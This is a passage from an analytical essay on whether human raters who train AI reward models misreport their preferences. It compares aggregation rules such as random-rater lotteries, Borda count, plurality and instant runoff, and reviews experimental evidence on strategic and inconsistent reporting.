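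$$\sum_z q(z)\,\big[\sigma(\langle\hat\theta, \alpha_z\rangle) - \mu_z\big]\,\alpha_z = 0, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fitted probabilities can be wrong for individual pairs, but the errors sum to zero when each is weighted by its pair's feature difference. A person's reward is linear in the features, so the errors also cancel in her expected reward.

Suppose raters pick the more detailed response 90% of the time on medical questions and 50% on cooking questions, and the model's only feature is detail. If both kinds of question are equally common, the fitted model picks the detailed response 70% of the time on both. Someone who gains w from the extra detail gets 0.7w on average. Copying random raters would give her 0.9w on medical questions and 0.5w on cooking questions, which also averages 0.7w.

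Suppose the labels are noiseless, meaning each rater always picks the response she prefers. A label matters only when the system in effect copies it, so a rater can't do better than label the response she wants, however many raters there are. In the two-rater example, rater 1 picks the lopsided output and rater 2 the balanced one, and the system chooses each half the time. Rater 1's earlier lie, reporting (1, −1), changes nothing, because she picks the lopsided output either way. Average welfare is 7/16, compared with 1/2 when the learner averages honest reports and 3/8 when it averages and she lies.

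Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this lottery belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules, which they call voting by issues. The system may settle each pair by any vote in which extra support never hurts a response, including a simple majority. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to these rules because each vote is between only two responses. The guarantee doesn't extend to a chatbot that composes its own answers, which chooses among far more responses.

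Truthfulness also doesn't hold exactly if raters waver. The system then copies a rater's lapses along with her considered choices, so she gains by answering as if her preferences were stronger. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the more she exaggerates, the more she gains, so no report is best. The possible gain is largest for moderate preferences. She can gain 0.28/K, the maximum, if she prefers a response by 1.3 units, but only 0.05/K if she prefers it by 0.1 and 0.03/K if she prefers it by 5.

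In this setting, a person exaggerates by always picking the response she likes better. Most people would call that honest if the instructions ask for it, but it removes information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier pool, 70% prefer the first output by 0.4 and 30% prefer the second by 1.8, so the second gives higher average welfare. The system chooses the first output 46% of the time if everyone wavers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and 70% of the time if everyone always picks the output they prefer. Universal exaggeration did much more harm under the averaging learner with a KL penalty, where it raised the first output's probability from 7% to 99.97%.

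The equivalence also depends on the training pairs matching the pairs the system is later used on. Suppose ten raters label two pairs without noise. One pair compares a long answer with jokes to a short plain one, and the other compares a short answer with jokes to a short plain one. In each pair, five raters pick the answer with jokes. One of the others likes long answers but dislikes jokes more than she likes length, so she honestly picks the plain answer both times.

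The developer then bans jokes, so the system chooses only between long and short plain answers. The fitted weights on length and jokes are both zero, so the system picks the long answer half the time. If the rater had falsely picked the long answer with jokes, six of the ten labels would have favoured it, and the system would pick the long plain answer 60% of the time. In a pool of 1,000, the same lie would raise that share by only 0.1 percentage points. Training a policy for high reward also changes which responses the system chooses between, so such mismatches are common in practice.

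### The price of the lottery

Copying a random rater's choice can be bad for the group. Suppose nine raters prefer response x by 1 unit and a tenth prefers response y by 10 units. Response y gives the higher average reward, by 0.1, but copying a random rater selects x nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the improvement over tossing a coin between the two responses. On that scale, the best policy, which always selects y, gains 0.05, while copying a random rater loses 0.04.

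They prove that no choice of lottery weights avoids this problem. For any weights, there are preferences under which the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best attainable welfare. In the worst cases, as in the example, a few people have a strong preference and a large majority slightly prefer the opposite.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a reward parameter to each participant in four datasets, then compared an equal-weight lottery with the best policy for average welfare. The losses were smaller in this comparison.

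| Dataset | What people chose between | Average split of opinion | Welfare lost by the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot responses | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | About 70–30 | 41.8% |

The lottery loses less welfare when people agree more. If all preferences were equally strong and every vote split 80–20, it would lose 40% of the attainable welfare, because it would pick the minority's choice a fifth of the time. The loss for Community Alignment is 26%, probably because some votes are much more lopsided than others and more welfare is at stake in those. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that, when people choose consistently, the lottery spreads welfare more evenly than the other mechanisms they compared.

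A developer with 20 raters might accept a loss of this size to get labels that nobody has a reason to distort. The lottery is less attractive with 20,000 raters, because a larger pool often reduces the gain from lying under other rules but doesn't reduce the lottery's loss, which comes from disagreement among raters.

### Picking the winner from the same labels

Many developers would rather always use the response with the highest score. Suppose the model can give each response y its own reward r_y, and raters compare every pair equally often. The condition for the best fit then becomes, for each response,

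$$\sum_{y'} \sigma(r_y - r_{y'}) = \sum_{y'} \mu_{y,y'}$$

where μ_{y,y′} is the share of raters who pick y over y′. With noiseless labels, the right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by K. The left-hand side increases with r_y, so the response with the highest reward is the one with the highest Borda count, in line with what Siththaranjan and colleagues proved.

The policy uses the same labels and fitted model as the lottery, but it picks the overall winner instead of sampling within pairs. That change alone gives labelers a reason again to mark down their favourite's main rival.

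Neither ε nor strategyproofness in the large (SP-L) distinguishes Borda count from plurality voting or instant runoff. Under all three, a single lie can switch the winner in a pool of any size, so the worst-case gain doesn't shrink as the pool grows. All three also satisfy SP-L. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares lying with voting honestly and bringing along people who agree. It defines a rule's manipulation leverage at pool size K as the smallest number k such that adding k or more copies of a voter's honest ranking always gets her an outcome at least as good as her best lie would.

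With A alternatives, a Borda count ballot gives A − 1 points to the first, A − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero. A rater who honestly ranks x first and y second puts x one point ahead of y. If she moves y to the bottom, she puts x ahead by A − 1 points, a gain of A − 2. Each extra copy of her honest ballot would add one point to x's lead over y, so the lie is worth A − 2 copies. Berker and colleagues prove that no lie is worth more than that. With five alternatives, a lie is therefore worth at most three extra honest votes, regardless of the number of raters.

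Under plurality voting, lying can help a rater as much as adding honest votes equal to about half the pool. Suppose 1,001 raters vote, 500 of them for y and 500 for z, and ties go to z. The last rater ranks x first, y second and z third. If she votes for y, y wins. If she votes honestly for x, she needs 500 more people to vote for x to get a result at least as good for her.

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Its leverage is higher still, at K − 1, enough copies to give the voter's favourite a majority. Extra copies of a voter's honest vote can hurt her. In an example by Berker and colleagues with 27 voters and five candidates, a voter gets her fourth choice if she is honest and her third if she lies. With two to six extra copies of her honest vote she gets her second choice, but with eight to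 eighteen she gets her last. This is why the definition requires "k or more" copies.

| Rule | 41 raters, 5 responses | 1,001 raters, 5 responses | 41 raters, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | At most 3 | At most 3 | At most 98 |
| Plurality | 20 | 500 | 20 |
| Instant runoff | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |

### Why majority rules do worse

High leverage comes with following majorities. Suppose that, whenever raters fall into two camps and everyone within a camp submits the same ranking, the larger camp gets its first choice. Berker and colleagues prove that any rule with this property that treats all voters alike has a leverage of at least (K − 1)/2 when K is odd. Their proof starts with three groups of (K − 1)/2 raters each:

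- the first ranks x over y over z;
- the second ranks y over z over x;
- the third ranks z over x over y.

Whichever response wins, one group gets its last choice. Suppose it is the first group, so z wins. If we remove all but one of that group's members, K raters remain. If the remaining member copies the second group's ranking, that ranking has a majority and y wins, which she prefers to z. Her lie therefore gets her a better result than the honest rankings of the (K − 1)/2 − 1 allies who were removed.

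Borda count avoids this by sometimes overruling a majority. If six raters rank x over y over z and five rank y over z over x, then x gets 12 points and y gets 16, so y wins although most raters put x first.

No rule that treats all voters alike and allows every alternative to win for some set of votes can do much better than Borda count in a large pool. Berker and colleagues prove that if such a rule's leverage stays below a fixed limit at every pool size, that limit is at least A − 2. This bound can fail if some alternatives can never win. For example, a rule that discards all but three fixed alternatives and applies Borda count to those has a leverage of 1, however many alternatives there were.

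Language models are a difficult case because A, the number of alternatives, can be enormous. If raters compare 16 candidate responses to a prompt, a lie under Borda count is worth up to 14 honest votes. With 64 candidates it is worth up to 62, which is more than the votes of everyone else in a pool of 40. Plurality's leverage in that pool is 20. Borda count has lower leverage than plurality only if there are more than about twice as many raters as alternatives. A developer with a small pool can reduce Borda count's leverage by asking raters to judge fewer candidates.

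### What leverage adds to epsilon

Unlike a bound on ε, leverage needs no assumption about how raters' gains compare. Two raters' rankings don't show which of them would gain more from seeing her second choice win instead of her third. Leverage also identifies absurd rules that satisfy SP-L. Under the odd-even rule, for example, every extra honest vote for the same response reverses the outcome, so no number of copies is reliably enough and the leverage is infinite.

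A policy that averages bounded rewards and picks the better of two outputs also has unbounded leverage. A rater who prefers one output by u adds u to its total lead if she reports honestly and up to 2BL if she exaggerates, so exaggerating is worth up to 2BL/u − 1 extra honest reports. With B = L = 1, that is one report if u is 1 and 199 if u is 0.01. Borda count limits exaggeration because the weakest preference counts for at least one point and the strongest for only A − 1.

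If comparisons are pooled and raters choose how many to answer, a rater can supply the extra copies herself. One who answers four times as many comparisons has the weight of four people. Under Borda count with five responses, answering honestly with this weight gets her at least as good an outcome as any lie she could tell with her original weight. A committed rater can therefore answer more comparisons honestly instead of finding out how others have answered. If the developer caps comparisons per rater to guard against dominant raters, she loses this option, though she can still recruit people who agree with her.

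Berker and colleagues analyse a game in which all voters choose at once whether to lie or to cast k extra honest votes. Under Borda count with k = A − 2, honesty is at least as good as lying, whatever the others choose. Under rules that follow majorities, no k guarantees that universal honesty is an equilibrium, even with three voters. If their rankings form a cycle like the one above and all are honest, each ranking has k + 1 copies and one voter gets her last choice. If she instead gives up her extra votes and copies the ranking of the voter who puts her second choice first, her second choice wins by k + 2 votes to k + 1.

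Leverage doesn't measure how often a lie would work or how much the liar would gain. It also applies only to rules that pick a single winner. A policy with a KL penalty gives some probability to every response, so the rest of the ranking matters too. Borda count looks much worse by a measure designed for full rankings. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) counts the pairs of alternatives that the final ranking orders as a voter would, and divides the number the voter can get by lying by the number she gets by being honest. This ratio has no upper limit under Borda count, because a voter may get no pairs by being honest but some by lying. In that case the ratio is infinite even if the lie wins her only one pair.

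Among the rules Lederer analyses, the one with the lowest ratio sorts alternatives by the worst rank any voter gives them. With A alternatives, its ratio is A − 2. But under that rule, a single rater can move any response to last place, or into a tie for last, in a pool of any size.

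## Do people misreport when their influence is small?

Limits on what a rater can gain by lying protect a reward model only if people tell the truth when the gain is negligible. Most evidence on whether they do comes from auctions, school assignment, elections and laboratory votes, where researchers can often learn people's true preferences or assign them preferences.

### Auctions, schools and courses

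Azevedo and Budish examined field evidence on five mechanisms that reward lying even when a participant is too small to affect the market: the pay-as-bid auction, the Boston mechanism for schools, two systems for assigning university courses, and the priority matching that some professions have used to place graduates in jobs. For all five, they found evidence that people misreport and that this harms efficiency or fairness. They found a much better record for mechanisms that are strategyproof in the large (SP-L), meaning that the expected gain from a lie vanishes as the market grows.

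Governments have sold bonds through both pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions, so the two can be compared directly. Bidders in pay-as-bid auctions considerably understate what the bonds are worth to them. In uniform-price auctions, researchers found negligible understatement with as few as 13 bidders, even though one bidder among 13 could sometimes move the price. Milton Friedman had argued that pay-as-bid auctions deter people who lack the expertise to bid strategically, and more kinds of bidder took part after the US Treasury switched to uniform pricing in the 1990s.

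The Boston mechanism also favours parents who understand it. They put a less popular school high on their list, while others waste their top places on popular schools that their children have no chance of getting into, and some children get none of the schools on their list. At Harvard Business School, which assigned courses by a draft, Budish and Cantillon had data on both students' submitted preferences and their true ones. Misreporting left the students worse off as a group than honesty would have, and some misreported in ways that did not serve their own interests.

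In 2013 the Wharton School replaced an easily manipulated system for assigning courses with one that is SP-L, and it advises its 1,600 students to report truthfully. Student surveys from the first two years were favourable, and administrators valued the truthful data they believed they were getting. But Wharton introduced the mechanism and the advice at the same time, so we can't separate the effect of having little influence from the effect of the advice.

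Markets also differ from preference learning in how much a person can lose by lying. Suppose a bidder in a uniform-price auction values a bond at 10 but bids 8. If the price turns out to be 9, she misses a profit of 1. If a learner averages scores, a rater who knows which way she wants the average to move doesn't take this risk, because exaggerating always moves it slightly that way. Bidders may be honest in uniform-price auctions because lying would probably cost them money, but that reason doesn't apply to raters.

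Some people misreport even when lying can't help them. Azevedo and Budish cite survey evidence that some American medical graduates misreport their preferences to the system that assigns them to hospitals, even though honesty is their best strategy, partly because they misunderstand the system. In laboratory experiments, people also misreport under other strategyproof mechanisms, though less often than under easily manipulated ones, and less often still when they can easily see why honesty is best. A developer can therefore expect some false reports under any guarantee, exact or approximate.

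### Votes in groups of three and five

In a laboratory vote, the experimenter knows which vote would be honest because the experimenter sets how much each participant earns from each outcome. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 120 participants vote in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant had a favourite division and earned more the closer the result came to it. Half the groups used the mean of the five proposals, and the other half used a normalized median, which takes the median proposal for each project and rescales the three medians to add up to 100.

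| | Mean | Normalized median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6% | 19% |
| Votes that matched the equilibrium Puppe and Rollmann predicted | 36% | 17% |
| Results identical to those of honest voting | 0% | 14% |
| Average earnings per round, in euro cents | 33 | 39 |

Under the mean, participants soon learned to exaggerate, as theory predicts. When they knew only their own preferences, 21% of votes were honest in the first round and 2% in the fifth. They could tell from each result which way to exaggerate, so they did not need to know what the others wanted. Puppe and Rollmann regard this as consistent with *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011), an earlier experiment in which groups chose a single quantity.

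The median results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people are honest when lying gains them nothing. In two of the experiment's four sets of preferences, the rescaling let one participant profit from a lie, but nobody in that position found it. For everyone else, honesty was a best response if the others were honest, yet 81% of all votes were false. Many of these lies had no effect. For example, a participant who wants less than the median for a project can ask for any amount below the median without changing it.

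Participants were more honest when their votes mattered. Those in the pivotal position voted honestly 30% of the time, and the others 16%. When participants could see each other's preferences, the figures were 42% and 19%. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that their results do not support the theory of partial honesty, according to which people tell the truth unless a lie gets them a better outcome. Some participants wrote that they had misreported to irritate the others.

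Nearly every rater in a large pool is like the participants whose votes made no difference. Such a rater has little reason to lie or to take care that the answer is true.

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied three-member committees that used Borda count to choose among four options. If all three members were honest, player A's second choice won with 10 points and her first choice came next with 9. By ranking her second choice last, she could make her first choice win by 9 points to 8 and earn an extra €1.50. The lie was risky because her third choice would also have 8 points and could win if another member voted unexpectedly. She would then earn €1.80 less than if her second choice had won.

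When player A knew the others' preferences but not their votes, she told this lie 14% of the time. When she could also see their votes, she lied in about half of the cases where lying would get her a better result. This supports the interim view of incentives, which assumes that a participant doesn't know exactly what the others have reported. Tyszler and Schram found in *Information and Strategic Voting* that information also affects strategic voting under plurality rule.

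Player A still misreported most of the time when she knew only the others' preferences and not their votes. She submitted her true ranking in about a quarter of cases and moved her second choice to the top in 47%. Many participants explained that they wanted to avoid a worse outcome. A developer who took the rankings with the second choice on top as a record of what people value would get the order of the top two options wrong.

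Players who knew nothing about the others also gave false rankings about a quarter of the time, even excluding those who said they had chosen at random. Kube and Puppe suspected that these players were trying to thwart a better-informed member, so they ran a follow-up with 96 people in which nobody had extra information. Players in the same two roles were honest 73% of the time, almost the same as before. Several questionnaire answers suggested that people who had come to a laboratory wanted to do more than copy out the preferences they had been given. A researcher who counted every false report as strategic would classify a quarter of these uninformed players as manipulators.

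The voting rule also affects how often people vote honestly. Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared three rules in the laboratory and found the most honest votes under plurality and the fewest under Borda count. Berker and colleagues proved that in a large electorate, a lie under Borda count is worth far fewer extra honest votes than one under plurality. But their result limits what lying can achieve and doesn't predict how often people will try it.

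### Does honesty increase with the size of the group?

Neither Puppe and Rollmann nor Kube and Puppe varied group size. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Matching in the Large*, did so for school assignment, increasing the number of students from 4 to 40. Truthful reporting rose under deferred acceptance and fell under the Boston mechanism.

A student never gains by lying under deferred acceptance, whether there are 4 students or 40, so honesty can't have risen because the gain from lying shrank. Something else about the larger group must have made people more truthful, or less inclined to experiment. The result therefore doesn't clearly support the distinction between mechanisms that reward lying in large markets and those that do not.

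Chen and colleagues then increased the number of participants to 4,000 by adding robots. When the robots reported truthfully, the size of the market had no effect on how often people chose their best response. When the robots' behaviour reflected that of real participants, people chose their best response more often in the larger market, under both mechanisms. Chen and colleagues think this is because people could predict more precisely what a large number of others would do. Under the Boston mechanism the best response may be to misreport, so people can become better at misreporting when the group is larger.

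A closer test for preference learning would use a rule that makes lying substantially beneficial in a small group but less so in a large one. For instance, researchers could repeat the budget experiment under the mean with groups of 5, 50 and 500.

National elections are much larger, and some people still vote strategically in them. *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting* (Meffert, 2011) puts the share at 5% to 15% of the electorate in most elections. The electorate includes many people who have no reason to vote strategically because their favourite is a leading candidate. If a fifth of voters preferred a candidate with no chance of winning, a rate of 10% could mean that half of them had switched to another candidate.

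With millions of voters, hardly anyone can expect to change the result. Strategic voters may overestimate their influence, or they may know it is tiny and vote strategically anyway, because marking one name takes no more effort than marking another.

The two explanations have different consequences for a developer. In the earlier example, where raters choose how cautious a model should be, a rater who loses the equivalent of 0.001 units of reward by lying stops lying once the pool reaches 200. If she believes her influence is ten times its actual size, she keeps lying until the pool reaches 2,000. The developer could correct her mistake by telling her how many others take part, as Wharton told its students. If she loses nothing by lying, the same information won't change her answer.

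### Answers that train an algorithm

People may also behave differently because they know that an algorithm will learn from them. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) ran an experiment in which participants' decisions trained an algorithm to make moral choices. They varied how much each participant's decisions affected the algorithm by changing where the training data came from. When each person had less influence, participants made more selfish decisions, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfishness. Neither changes in incentives nor effects on other people explained this. Klockmann and colleagues attribute it to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less accountable for a result that many others helped to produce.

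A participant who acts more selfishly when she has less influence may be honest in both cases. She might sincerely prefer the generous option when the algorithm depends on her and the selfish one when it hardly does. Strategyproofness is defined by whether she can gain by misreporting a fixed true preference, so it doesn't account for a preference that changes with the size of the pool. If raters behave the same way, a developer who recruits 4,000 of them instead of 40 could get less strategic answers and a more selfish model.

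The generous answers could also be the distorted ones. Someone who wants an algorithm to be kinder than she is has a reason to answer more generously than she acts, and a stronger reason when her answers have more influence. If people do this, the answers they give when they have little influence more accurately reflect how they behave, though not necessarily how they want the algorithm to behave. To distinguish between the two explanations, an experimenter would have to ask participants separately what they want the algorithm to do.

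Some paid online workers misreport for a different reason, which is to get better-paid tasks. Hao and Duan point to studies in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, lied on screening questions about their age, background, experience or equipment. A worker who lies to get a job keeps the whole gain, however many others do the same. Her lie shows that she will misreport for money, but not that she would misreport to change a model's behaviour slightly. Hao and Duan also mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to give their forecasts more weight.

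### Strategy or noise?

Raters often contradict themselves without any apparent motive. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material. In the PRISM dataset, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving the same reply 10, 50 and 100.

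Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Random errors of this size can matter more than a single liar. The PRISM pairs differed by 24 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the error in each rating has a standard deviation of about 21 points. The average of 40 ratings then has a random error of about 3.3 points, and the average of 4,000 has one of 0.33. A liar who moves her rating from one end of the scale to the other shifts these averages by 2.5 and 0.025 points. When everyone exaggerates, the shift in the average, which was 12% of the scale in the caution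 example, doesn't shrink as the number of ratings grows.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency doesn't average out either, because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms are also more permissive. They report that filtering out these raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this claim, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdicts with the full pool's. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

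Verdicts from such small groups are unreliable even if every rater is consistent. When 60% of a large pool considers a prompt harmful, a random group of five reaches the opposite verdict 32% of the time. Removing the less consistent half of raters would raise the pool's average harm rating by about 6.6 points. The paper describes this increase as 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves.

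The measure of inconsistency in this analysis is also questionable. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of her ratings, and it does not use repeated ratings. Someone who carefully gives a mild self-harm prompt 20 and a severe one 90 can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who gives every self-harm prompt 100 looks perfectly consistent. The second person also has the higher average, so the measure may produce part of the link between consistency and severity. The 18.6% figure is good evidence that verdicts depend on which raters a developer keeps, but weak evidence about how many verdicts are due to noise.

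Filtering out inconsistent raters could even remove honest raters and keep strategic ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest rater who prefers one response by 0.4 units of reward picks it 60% of the time, so she contradicts herself 48% of the time when she sees the same pair twice. A rater who exaggerates the same preference by always picking that response never contradicts herself.

To separate strategic answers from random errors, an experimenter could pay raters according to how the trained model behaves, so that their true preferences are known. The experimenter would tell some raters that their answers will train the model and others that they won't, and would also vary how many raters they are told are taking part. Random errors should be about equally common in every group, while strategic answers should lean towards the outcome each rater wants and appear only among raters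 told that their answers will train the model.

None of these experiments tested paid raters who compare a language model's responses. They therefore don't show how often such raters distort their answers to steer a model, or whether they do so less when they know the pool has 4,000 members instead of 40. If a quarter of raters give false answers for no strategic reason, as in the Borda experiment, a test with only about 330 raters in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share to 35%.
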